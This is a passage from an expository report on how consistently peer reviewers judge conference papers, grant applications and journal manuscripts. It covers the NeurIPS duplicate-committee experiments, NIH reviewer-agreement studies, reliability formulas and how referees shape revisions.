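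Regression to the mean explains much of this. In 2014 the two committees' average scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.55. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top 25%. The bar is then 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the accepted papers average 1.27. A second committee will give them an average of 0.55 × 1.27, or 0.70, which is right at the bar, so about half pass again. If the conference accepts only the top 3%, the bar rises to 1.88 and the accepted papers average 2.27, but the second committee's average for them is only 1.25, so most fail.

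Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, built a simulation of this kind and fitted it to the two experiments. If committees chose talks by reviewers' average scores alone, the second would repeat 24% of the first's choices in the simulation, and about 25% using the actual scores from 2021. In the real decisions, the overlap was only 11%. The chairs who made them also considered things like how widely a paper would interest people, and evidently they disagreed about those too. In the simulation, a stricter conference also misses a larger share of the best papers. One that accepts a quarter of its papers picks 63% of the top quarter on shared quality, and one that accepts a tenth picks only 51% of the top tenth.

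In 2018, Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, had two committees of twelve judge all 51 submissions to one track of the European Symposium on Algorithms. She was looking for a clear gap between the good papers and the rest, where a conference could set its bar. She reports in *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, published by Communications of the ACM, that there was none. For acceptance rates between 14% and 40%, the overlap between the two committees' lists of accepted papers moved erratically between 54% and 70%.

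Bast did find a clear bottom group. Clear rejects were papers with at least one lowest score and no positive scores. One committee had 20 of them and the other had 17, and neither considered accepting any of the other's. Nine papers received only top scores from one committee, and the other committee rejected four of them. Committees therefore seem to recognise weak papers more consistently than strong ones. The experiment was small, but these counts are better evidence for that than the raw percentages.

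### How much of a score other reviewers share

Committees average several opinions, so they should be more consistent than their members. Cortes and Lawrence fitted their version of the score sum to about 6,000 scores from 2014 and estimated a variance of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for severity, and 1.27 for taste and occasion noise together. With severity removed, about half of the variation in a reviewer's scores is not shared with other reviewers, and they call this half subjective.

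They regard the correlation of 0.55 between committees as support for this estimate, because the model predicts 0.50. But the 0.50 is a prediction for one reviewer against another, and the 0.55 is a correlation between averages of about three. Averaging cancels much of the individual opinion, so with these variances the averages should correlate at 0.75. Working backwards from the measured figure gives a much lower value for single reviewers:

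*0.55 / (3 − 2 × 0.55) = 0.29*

The 2021 experiment, where the averages correlated at 0.586, gives a similar answer: 0.26 if a typical committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares reviewers' scores for pairs of papers at 46 conferences and finds that two reviewers favored the same paper 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, so this different kind of data roughly agrees.

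A recent estimate of disagreement, made without duplicate reviews, may have the same problem. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used 134,912 public reviews of 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, another large machine learning conference. It separated each year's variation in scores into differences between papers and differences between reviewers of the same paper. It then fitted a model to past decisions to predict whether a set of scores would lead to acceptance, simulated two committees for every paper, and counted how often they disagreed. With the number of reviewers that ICLR typically used each year, the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years.

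Huang tested the method by adjusting the simulation for ICLR 2021 to the acceptance rate in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, using the 2014 result only as a reference point. Simulated committees of four reviewers disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while the real committees disagreed on 26.6%, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. Simulated committees of three disagreed on 24.0%, which is within the margin of error, but public records suggest that four was the usual number. So the simulated committees probably agreed too often. When Huang let the final decisions vary at random for a given set of scores, the figure for four reviewers rose to 25.7%, so noise in the area chairs' decisions could account for the gap.

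Discussion among reviewers could also account for it. Committee members read one another's reviews and often move their scores closer together before scores are final. A model fitted to those scores will count this convergence as shared quality. This may have inflated Cortes and Lawrence's estimate, since their simulation predicted that 63% of acceptances would repeat and only about 50% did.

Huang is an independent researcher working alone, describes the results as exploratory, and registered the analysis plan after fitting the models. The test against NeurIPS is also lenient in one direction, because a simulation with reviewers about twice as noisy would have passed it. The ICLR figures suggest that the NeurIPS results were not limited to two years of one conference, and they are probably a little low.

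The correlation between single reviewers is about 0.3, the same as in the best-of-n example. If scores follow a bell curve, a second reviewer has a 38% chance of agreeing that a paper belongs in the top quarter. The chance is 51% for two committees of three and 25% for unrelated judgments. It is probably lower than 38% for successive drafts of one report, because they differ less than papers by different authors do.

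### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also checked the reviewers' judgments against citations seven years later, an imperfect standard. Among the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, the correlation between a paper's average score and the logarithm of its citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Even so, one rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

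Some of the difference may arise because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which tends to weaken the correlation with citations. Later data also suggest a weak relationship rather than none. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports correlations of 0.09 to 0.10 for papers accepted at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, and 0.12 to 0.19 for ICLR from 2018 to 2023.

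Authors may judge their own papers better than reviewers do. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked people with several submissions to a 2023 machine learning conference to rank their own papers. Among accepted papers, those ranked first averaged 27 citations over the next 16 months and those ranked last averaged 14. Sorting the same authors' papers by final review score gave 26 and 18, a difference that was not statistically significant. Review scores did no better among rejected papers, where the averages were 10 and 9. This fits poorly with Cortes and Lawrence's finding that scores work for weak papers, although comparing papers by the same author over a short period is a harder test.

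Citations also depend on how fashionable a topic is, and reviewers are not trying to predict them. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) instead measures how much a paper disrupted later research, and accepted and rejected ICLR papers scored almost identically. In the 2014 data, citations correlated more strongly with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25) than with their quality scores. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to use.

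### Disagreement near the bar

Defenders of peer review can reply that this is unsurprising, because many submissions are about equally good and the cutoff for acceptance has to fall somewhere among them, so a small difference in enthusiasm decides whether a paper is accepted. The 2021 chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews for papers with split decisions, and 48% of the area chairs' answers described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. If decisions that the area chairs had marked as movable count as agreeing with the neighboring decision, the share of split decisions falls from 23% to 16%.

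*Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (2014) rejects the idea that papers have a single quality score. It argues that different papers have merits that appeal to different people, and that complete agreement between committees would be a sign of groupthink. In a comment below the post, one of the 2014 chairs reports checking whether the committee that rejected a paper had found a fatal flaw that the other had missed. The chair found no such case, and the reasons for the different scores mostly seemed to be matters of opinion.

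The reply works well for weak papers. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper from the bottom half has a 5% chance of acceptance, while one ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% has a 51% chance. Because the bottom half is so large, it still accounts for about a tenth of the accepted papers. The reply works less well for the 26 papers that one committee selected for talks and the other rejected, since the committee that selected them did not think they were borderline. In 2021, the two committees also reached opposite decisions on 24 papers on which each was unanimous. After seeing the other committee's reviews, area chairs stood by their own committee's decision in 45% of their answers and preferred the other committee's in only 7%.

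More agreement would not necessarily make an acceptance worth more. When Arbuzov and colleagues added a bias that all reviewers share, in favor of polished presentation, the share of acceptances that a second committee would repeat rose from about 50% to 56%. But the chance of acceptance for a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% on quality fell from 75% to 66%. *APRES* (2026) reports that AI reviewers agree with one another more than the NeurIPS committees did, but that agreement may also come from a shared bias. Lawrence, in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, concludes that inconsistent errors are better than consistent ones. An author whom one committee wrongly rejects can submit the paper elsewhere, but that helps little if every committee makes the same mistake.

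## Grant reviewers scoring the same applications

Funding agencies choose reviewers who know an application's subject and ask them for detailed critiques, which might make grant reviewers agree more than conference reviewers do. The best-known test concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. NIH keeps its reviews confidential, so Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recruited 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 real cancer research applications under NIH's procedures. Reviewers listed the strengths and weaknesses of each application they received and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

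The scores showed no agreement. The intraclass correlation was zero, and Krippendorff's alpha was close to it. Two scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications, according to The Upshot's *Why the Medical Research Grant System Could Be Costing Us Great Ideas* (2018).

Reviewers agreed no more in their written critiques than in their scores. They found different strengths and weaknesses in the same applications. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), Elizabeth Pier says that individual reviewers were very consistent with themselves, but that there was no consistency in how different people turned a count of weaknesses into a score. As a hypothetical example, three weaknesses might mean a 2 from one reviewer and a 5 from another. A funder can correct for a reviewer who is harsh about everything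 only if that reviewer scores enough applications to reveal the pattern, and this analysis had at most two scores per reviewer.

NIH had funded 16 of the 25 applications at the first attempt and the other nine only after the applicants revised them. The new reviewers read the rejected versions of those nine and scored them no worse than the other 16. If new reviewers cannot tell the rejected versions from the accepted applications, some of the nine may have succeeded the second time mainly because different people read them, or because the same people happened to score them higher, though the revisions may well have improved them too.

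### Agreement inside one room

NIH reviewers normally meet after writing their critiques, and discussion might be expected to settle their differences. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) filmed four panels of 8 to 12 reviewers for *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, a companion study using the same 25 applications. Before each panel met, three of its reviewers scored each application. The panel discussed the half with the best average scores, the three reviewers announced final scores, and then everyone else voted. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha at each stage, both among the members of a panel and between the average scores of different panels.

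| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Three reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion greatly increased agreement within every panel, but it did not bring the panels closer to one another and may have moved them apart. Among the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel average grew from 0.7 points before discussion to 1.3 after. With so few applications, this increase is only borderline significant (p = 0.051), so it is safer to conclude that discussion did not reduce the differences between panels than that it increased them.

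The recordings give an idea of how this happens. In one panel, the three reviewers of an application given the pseudonym Molloy each announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed their scores to 5. Another panel started from the same average for Molloy, 3.0, and ended at 3.0. Both panels reached a consensus, but the first had settled on a stricter idea of what a 4 means after a remark that the second panel never heard.

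Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, call this "local norming". They report that panels that spent more time talking about scores converged more, with a correlation of 0.94, though four panels provide only weak evidence. NIH's procedure itself produces some of the convergence, because NIH expects the other panel members to vote within the range that the three reviewers announce, and to say so if they don't. The closest precedent that Pier and colleagues cite is a Finnish experiment that randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels and gave both the same 65 applications. Discussion did not improve reliability there either.

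### What averaging can do

Before discussion, panels agreed with each other more than individual reviewers did, because each panel's score averaged three scores. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much more reliable an average is than a single score.

Suppose a reviewer's scores have a variance of 1, of which shared quality contributes *r* and everything else contributes 1 − *r*. Now average the scores of *n* reviewers. Shared quality is the same in all of the scores, so it still contributes *r*. The rest varies independently from one reviewer to the next, and averaging *n* independent quantities divides their variance by *n*. The reliability of the average, *R*, is the part of its variance that comes from shared quality:

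*R = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.2, three reviewers give 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

The first few reviewers help most. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number needed to reach a chosen reliability:

*n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))*

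For a target of 0.8 and a single-reviewer reliability of 0.2, the formula gives 0.64 / 0.04, or sixteen reviewers. The last section's estimate of 0.29 for single NeurIPS reviewers came from the same formula, solved for *r*. The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, but they often are not, as a later section describes.

The formula fits the NIH panels' scores well before discussion. Across all four panels, a single score had a reliability of 0.084, so averages of three should have a reliability of 0.22, and the measured figure was 0.23. Discussion breaks the formula's assumption that reviewers score independently. If three reviewers with a reliability of 0.2 all adopt the opinion of the most forceful one, they agree perfectly, but their average is still one person's opinion. The scores of two such panels would correlate at 0.2, instead of the 0.43 expected if the reviewers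 had scored independently. Discussion could also do better than averaging, if the person who persuades the others has noticed a real flaw. Other panels should then tend to notice it too, which would raise agreement between panels, but agreement did not rise among these four.

### The objection from a narrow range

The main objection to the finding of zero agreement is that the study used only strong applications. All 25 eventually won funding in some version, which puts them in roughly the top 18% of what NIH receives. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in quality, so it falls when the applications differ less. For example, if the variance from reviewers' disagreements is 2, reliability is 0.33 when the variance in quality is 1, but only 0.09 when the variance in quality is 0.2.

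Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, tested the objection on 2,076 applications from the full range that NIH receives. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. For 72 applications to another biomedical program, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. When the researchers dropped the worst applications, the estimated reliability fell to exactly zero in both sets once fewer than about 70% of the applications remained. When they dropped the best applications instead, the estimate reached zero only once fewer than about 45% remained. They also show that the usual estimation method can return exactly zero when the true value is positive, because two or three scores per application are too few to measure a small variance.

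Their demonstration overstates the effect, however, because they chose each subset using the same scores from which they calculated its reliability. Choosing applications by their average score forces the averages into a narrow band, while the individual scores behind each average stay as far apart as before. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a single reviewer's reliability is 0.34. For the top 18% by the average of three scores, an estimate from those same scores comes out at zero. But the applications still differ in quality, and new reviewers would have a reliability of 0.21. (If the first selection had picked the top 18% on shared quality without any error, the figure would be 0.10.)

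The 25 applications are closer to the second case, since NIH's panels chose them and other people rescored them. Erosheva and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval for the original estimate as 0 to 0.14. The narrow range of quality among the applications therefore explains much of the difference between 0.34 and zero, but perhaps not all of it, since nine of them were versions that NIH had rejected.

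Later results are also evidence that reviewers' scores are not completely arbitrary. *Does peer review choose the best science?* found that, among grants NIH had funded, those with worse scores produced fewer citations and patents. The relationship is weak, though, and *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* concluded that peer review has limited value when an agency can fund only about 10% of applications.

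The objection does not apply to the panel result. All four panels drew on the same narrow pool, so a lack of variation in quality cannot explain why agreement rose sharply within panels but not between them. The objection also doesn't change the figure of 0.61, which Erosheva and colleagues describe as good reliability. If scores follow a bell curve and a funder accepts the top 18% using averages with that reliability, a second set of three reviewers would choose only about half of the applications the first set chose. The NeurIPS committees agreed with each other about as often.

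A narrow range is the right one to study for some purposes. A funder that has already rejected the weak applications must choose among the rest, and the choice between two late drafts of a report is narrower still. Erosheva and colleagues reply that NIH asks reviewers to place each application on a scale covering everything it might receive. Reviewers might plausibly make finer distinctions if they were asked only to compare the best applications, but nobody in these studies asked them to do that.

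### Estimates from other funders

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) uses data from an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, giving about 26 reviews per proposal. It estimates that three reviewers give a reliability of 0.2 for the overall score and that twelve are needed for 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, both figures imply a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.08, so reaching 0.8 would take 48 reviewers.

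These proposals had all eventually won funding too, but the objection that they covered a narrow range of quality is weaker here, because half were first versions that NIH had not funded. The original panels gave that half an average score of 3.9, compared with 1.9 for the funded half, so they evidently saw a large difference that the new reviewers mostly did not. This may be partly because the new reviewers read the proposals under invented names. Real NIH reviewers know who the applicants are, and a shared impression of an applicant's reputation would make them agree more.

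The ratings of the investigator's record suggest something similar. With three reviewers, these ratings had a reliability of about 0.3, the highest of any criterion, and Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were just counting past grants and publications. Reviewers can agree on a count even if it is weak evidence of the proposal's quality. Ratings of the research's significance would need about 20 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5.

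Estimates from other countries fall between the two NIH figures. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analyzes 23,414 ratings from the Austrian Science Fund. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 89,284 reviews for four Norwegian funders. The table combines results from both studies with others that Erosheva and colleagues collected. The last two columns use the Spearman–Brown formula.

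| Funder | One reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, full range | 0.34 | 0.61 | 8 |
| US National Science Foundation | 0.18–0.37 | 0.40–0.64 | 7–19 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 0.51 | 12 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 | 10–19 |
| Australian Research Council | 0.15–0.17 | 0.35–0.38 | 20–23 |
| NIH, 48 proposals eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.20 | 48 |

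The National Science Foundation (NSF) figures come from a later analysis of an earlier experiment. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, sent 150 NSF proposals, half already funded, to new reviewers. Funding proposals by the new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the original decisions, compared with half if the decisions had been made by coin toss.

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) repeatedly drew random samples from the scores that panel members had given 2,705 proposals to Australia's medical research council, to see how the funding decisions would change. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* reports that 9% of proposals always won funding, 61% never did, and 29% sometimes did. The panel members had already discussed the proposals together. If discussion makes scores converge within a panel, as it did in the NIH experiment, a different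 panel would probably change more decisions than this resampling suggests.

Some studies report much better agreement, but they may be measuring how close the scores are rather than how reliably reviewers distinguish between applications. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers of applications for European research fellowships agreed closely, and suggests that this is partly because most applications were strong and scored well. When all the scores are high, they are close together even if the remaining differences are random. In the Norwegian data, the Foundation Dam's reviewers agreed more closely than any other funder's, with scores about half a point from the average on a seven-point scale. They also had the lowest reliability, 0.18, because scores hardly differed from one application to another.

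*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) puts the usual correlation between grant reviewers at 0.2 to 0.4 and notes that this limits how closely a language model can agree with them. The limit is higher than 0.2 to 0.4, however, because a model that perfectly measured what reviewers' scores have in common would correlate with a single reviewer's scores at the square root of the correlation between reviewers, or 0.45 to 0.63. A model can therefore agree with a human reviewer better than a second human does without having learned that reviewer's taste.

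### Whether disagreement is information

Many defenders of peer review don't see low agreement as a fault. The statistician John Bailar argued in 1991 that editors and funders pick reviewers for their different expertise, so too much agreement would suggest that some of them are redundant. For example, a statistician may find an error in the sample size that a clinician misses, while the clinician sees that no patient would accept the treatment. Both of their scores would be useful even though they would disagree.

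This changes what a funder should do with the scores, but it doesn't make one reviewer's approval more informative. If the clinician approves an application, the statistical error is still there. The philosopher Carole Lee defends this kind of disagreement, but in a passage quoted in *peer review agreement* she concedes that the outcome can depend arbitrarily on which perspectives the reviewers bring.

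Disagreement that comes from expertise should still be there two weeks later. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, had 605 experienced reviewers score short summaries of mock NIH applications, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again after two weeks. The researchers analyzed each summary separately, so the correlation between the two rounds shows how much of the reviewers' disagreement about one summary lasted.

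For a summary with no weaknesses, 61% of the variation in overall scores persisted between rounds. For summaries with weaknesses, 62% persisted if both the method and the investigator were risky, 53% if only the investigator was, and none if only the method was. The last three figures come from groups of 26 to 30 reviewers and are very uncertain. Even in the most favorable case, nearly 40% of the disagreement was occasion noise, which expertise cannot explain. The part that persisted includes severity as well as expertise. However, a short summary gives specialists less to notice than a full application. The change from numbers and verbal labels in the first round to verbal labels alone in the second may also have added some noise.

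Comparisons of specialists with other reviewers are less clear. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that reviewers picked for their knowledge of an application's field would agree more, but their scores differed by about 15% more than those of other reviewers. The researchers suggest that specialists see more issues on which informed people can differ, as the defense would predict. Specialists might equally have stronger preferences about how research in their field should be done. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, expertise made almost no difference to whether two reviewers agreed that an application deserved funding. Whether their expertise was high or low, pairs agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications and only 33% to 35% of the best ones. If disagreement came mainly from complementary knowledge, it is hard to see why reviewers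 would disagree so much less about weak applications.

Some of the disagreement is only about how to use the scale. In *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), public health professors scored more accurately and agreed more after watching a short training video about NIH's scoring criteria, including those with experience as reviewers. Teaching reviewers what each score means doesn't remove any useful difference in perspective. But the gain may be small. In the Norwegian data, adjusting every score for the reviewer's general harshness or leniency reduced disagreement by only 1.5%, and Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review of ten trials that found no clear evidence for any method of training reviewers.

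*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* tested whether applications that divided reviewers turned out better than their average scores suggested, as they might if disagreement were a sign of something valuable, such as a risky idea that only some experts appreciate. It covered 227 funded biomedical applications, most of which had about ten reviewers. Applications with better average scores led to more citations, but the amount of disagreement made no difference. The study could not include applications that a few reviewers loved and the funder rejected, where ignoring a minority opinion would have done the most harm.

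## Authors revising to satisfy journal referees

Journal referees often ask for changes before they approve a paper, whereas grant reviewers usually score an application as it stands. An editor sends a submitted paper to a few specialists and, if their reports are favorable enough, invites the author to "revise and resubmit". The author changes the paper and answers the comments one by one, and the referees read the new version. This can go on for several rounds. The referees who approve a published paper are therefore often the same people who told the author what to change.

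### Giving in to referees

The economist Bruno Frey argued in *Publishing as Prostitution?* (2003) that journal refereeing makes academics abandon their own ideas. Their careers depend on publishing in refereed journals, so they do whatever the anonymous referees demand. He calls this intellectual prostitution, which he defines as "acting against one's convictions in order to get a reward" (reprinted in *Academics as Prostitutes*). Referees can demand changes even though, unlike the editor, they have no stake in the journal.

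*Peer Review and the Social Construction of Knowledge in the Management Discipline* (Bedeian, 2004) provides the best-known figures on this, from a survey of 173 lead authors whose articles appeared in two leading management journals between 1999 and 2001. Nearly 25% admitted that, to placate a referee or editor, they had made changes they believed were incorrect, and 38.7% thought the requested revisions reflected somebody's personal preferences. Authors can be wrong about which version is correct, and the survey leaves out anyone who refused to make changes and never got published, but a quarter is still a lot for something so embarrassing to admit.

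Frey's remedy is to let the editor alone decide whether a paper is worth publishing. Referees would only suggest improvements, which the author could ignore. *The as-is journal review process* (Tsang and Frey, 2006) proposes a single round of review. Referees would still comment, but they could recommend only acceptance or rejection (Klein, 2007, *The As-Is Journal Review Process*). An acceptance would then be easier to interpret, because the referees would be judging work that the author wrote without their instructions. But a paper with one serious, fixable mistake would have to be either rejected or accepted with the mistake, which the author could then choose to correct.

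One reply to Frey is that referees are often right. Bedeian, who shares much of Frey's complaint, accepts that well-matched referees improve papers and that authors are grateful for their suggestions. He wants editors to insist that authors correct factual errors but let them decide debatable points. Some defenders of detailed reviewing say it teaches researchers from less privileged institutions what leading journals expect. *Developmental Reviewing* (2025) argues that reviewing meant to develop authors has had bad effects on them, and recommends that reviewers concentrate on improving the research.

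Oliver (2016), in *Revolt of the reviewers*, complains that sociology journals add new reviewers at each round, so authors chase shifting and incompatible demands. A new reviewer who only judged the revised paper would be a held-out rater, and would help show whether the first reviewers' approval transfers to others. But the journal also asks the author to satisfy the new reviewer, who then becomes another rater guiding the revisions.

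### Which parts of a paper change

Authors who revised papers for *Administrative Science Quarterly*, a leading journal of organization studies, rewrote the theory sections most and usually changed the methods and data analysis very little. David Strang and Kyle Siler found this by surveying 52 recent authors about their experience of review and comparing submitted papers with the published versions. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (Stephen, 2022) summarizes their results. Referees objected mainly to a paper's theoretical framing and its links to earlier literature. If they had mostly found mistakes in the research, revision should have changed the methods and analysis more often. The exceptions were papers that challenged an established theory, which drew more criticism, particularly of their methods, and changed more.

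Strang and Dokshin later confirmed the pattern with software that compared the wording of 38 papers before and after review at the same journal. Authors had revised the theory and discussion sections heavily and the methods sections only a little. Authors who rewrote more also tended to change more of their references and hypotheses.

The turnover in hypotheses is the more worrying of these. The author normally has the results before a referee reads such a paper, so a hypothesis added during revision is not a prediction, although readers of the published version may take it for one. Bedeian describes referees asking authors to recast or drop hypotheses, especially ones the data did not support. These changes may please a referee who likes a tidy story, but they make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Center for Open Science is testing a possible safeguard with several journals in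 *The Registered Revisions Project*. Editors accept a paper in principle based on a plan for revising it, which should reduce the pressure to produce a particular result.

Sociology shows much the same pattern. For *Frame Search and Re-search*, Misha Teplitskiy compared papers from the American Sociological Association's annual meetings with the versions that two leading journals published between 2006 and 2012. The theoretical framing changed more than the data analysis. He suggests that authors and reviewers negotiate the framing because it is more flexible than the data. Time may matter too, since writing a new introduction takes a week or two and collecting new data can take years. Some of the rewriting may have happened before any referee saw the paper.

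A change of framing can still be worthwhile. A referee may know of an earlier study that explains the results better, and most readers would then prefer the new version. But referees with different backgrounds are likely to want different framings. Bedeian argues that another set of referees would have led to a different paper, and not necessarily a worse one.

Medical reviewers concentrate more on methods. Stephen cites a study of manuscripts about drug trials in which most criticism concerned poor design and incomplete reporting, and much less concerned theory. Comments on design and reporting are more likely to identify faults that other readers would recognize.

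### Whether revision makes papers better

Goodman, Berlin and two colleagues tested directly whether review improves manuscripts in 1994, by having physicians score medical papers on a quality checklist before and after it. According to Stephen's summary, the overall score improved modestly, with the clearest gains in how authors discussed the certainty and significance of their results and how far those results applied to other patients. Most readers would consider more careful claims an improvement, whichever referee asked for them.

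Other comparisons that Stephen reviews also found small effects.

| Study | Papers compared | Change after review |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman and colleagues | Medical manuscripts | Modestly higher quality scores |
| Roberts and colleagues | Medical manuscripts | Slightly more readable, median length up 2.6% |
| Carneiro and colleagues | Biology preprints and published versions | Marginally better reporting on average, worse in 27% of pairs |
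| Klein and colleagues | Preprints, mostly in physics and mathematics | Little change in titles, abstracts or text |

Carneiro and colleagues' 27% probably includes some papers that did not get worse, because small scoring errors can make a tiny gain look like a loss. Their checks covered things like whether authors reported blinding and gave details of the analysis. A paper can do well on these and still be wrong or unimportant, so the scores are evidence only about improvements in reporting.

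Stephen's own study compared 40 preprints in public health, psychology and research on peer review with their published versions. She also read the referees' reports and the authors' replies. Referees criticized theory, methods and writing about equally, but their criticism had limited effect on the final content. She measured changes in meaning by comparing how often each word appeared in the two versions. This method detects a rewritten introduction much better than a corrected number, so it could miss some of the most valuable fixes.

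These comparisons also lack a control group. Authors might have improved their papers anyway by rereading them after three months, and journal editing accounts for some of the changes. The studies of published papers leave out papers that journals rejected after revision. Even so, gains this small would be surprising if referees' requests usually made papers much better.

### When a referee wants a citation

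Citing a referee's work is one easily identified way for authors to accommodate the referee. Researchers benefit from being cited, so a referee may be kinder to a paper that cites their work. Adding a reference takes the author almost no effort and usually matters little to anyone else.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, tested whether reviewers favour papers that cite their work. They studied two conferences, ICML 2020 in machine learning and EC 2021 in economics and computation, using papers with at least one reviewer the paper cited and at least one it did not. They compared reviewers of the same paper to control for its quality, and adjusted for each reviewer's expertise, seniority and interest in reviewing the paper.

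At EC, reviewers scored papers that cited them 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). At ICML, which used a six-point scale, the difference was 0.16 points (0.05 to 0.27) in one analysis and 0.42 (0.10 to 0.73) in a stricter one that matched similar reviewers but included only 60 papers. A full extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so 0.23 points would move it up 2% or 3%, which matters mainly for papers near the acceptance threshold.

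A reviewer might have a good reason to mark down a paper for ignoring relevant work. Stelmakh and colleagues found few such cases. At EC, reviewers flagged missing references in 110 of the reviews that qualified for the analysis, and only three of these were valid complaints about the reviewer's own work. The study is observational, so cited reviewers could be more lenient for some reason the researchers did not measure.

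These scores came from the first round of review. In *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, Adrian Barnett followed papers through revision. He used 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish every version of a paper with its reviews. He compared reviewers of the same paper and estimated how often they approved it outright.

| | Approved version 1 | Approved later versions |
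|---|---|---|
| Paper does not cite the reviewer | 51% | 48% |
| Paper cites the reviewer | 46% | 60% |
| Review does not mention the reviewer's own work | 51% | 51% |
| Review mentions the reviewer's own work | 37% | 14% |

In the first round, reviewers whose work was cited were no more likely to approve, which conflicts with Stelmakh and colleagues' result. The difference may arise because these journals publish their reviews, which may restrain reviewers, and, unlike a conference, do not limit how many papers they accept. But in later rounds, the odds of approval were 1.61 times as high for cited reviewers as for uncited ones.

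The low approval rates in the last row are weak evidence that reviewers punish missing citations, because approval rates were almost as low among reviewers who mentioned other people's work. A reviewer who is satisfied with a paper has little reason to list further reading. Barnett has better evidence from 441 reviews in which reviewers brought up their own work after the first version had not cited it. When the second version cited them, 92% approved, compared with 76% when it did not.

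If the citation caused the whole difference, about one in six of the approvals in the first group depended on it. The real share is probably smaller, because authors who added a citation on request likely followed the reviewer's other advice too, and this comparison did not match reviewers of the same paper. 6% of all reviews mentioned the reviewer's own work, so citations can explain only a small part of what referees approve.

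### Trying another journal

An author who does not want to make the changes referees request can send the paper to another journal. *Strategies for revising and resubmitting papers to refereed journals* surveyed 249 British and American management scholars. Most preferred to revise for the original journal, but some would submit to another under certain circumstances, sometimes without revising.

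Peters and Ceci (1982) ran the most famous test of what a second set of referees would do. They took twelve articles already published in prestigious psychology journals, replaced the authors' affiliations with invented, low-status ones, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it. Lorig (2026) reports in *Publishing Without Journals* that only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that an article had appeared before, and that after reviewing the nine undetected articles, the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

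The original approvals appeared not to transfer at all, but the design cannot show why, because the referees and the affiliations changed together and there was no comparison group. For comparison, Peters and Ceci would have needed to resubmit some articles with the prestigious affiliations intact and some that the journals had previously rejected. The authors' status could well have mattered. Lorig cites a controlled experiment at a 2017 conference in which reviewers who could see the authors' identities favored famous authors and institutions more than reviewers of the same papers who could not.

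Nine articles is also a very small sample. A journal that accepted one paper in five at random would have a 44% chance of rejecting at least eight of the nine. If new referees would accept half of the papers already accepted, as in the NeurIPS experiments, the chance would be only 2%. The result therefore suggests that these articles did worse than a change of referees alone would explain, which fits a bias against unknown institutions. The result is weak evidence of how often a journal would reverse its decisions if only the referees changed.

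### The stated bar and the effective bar

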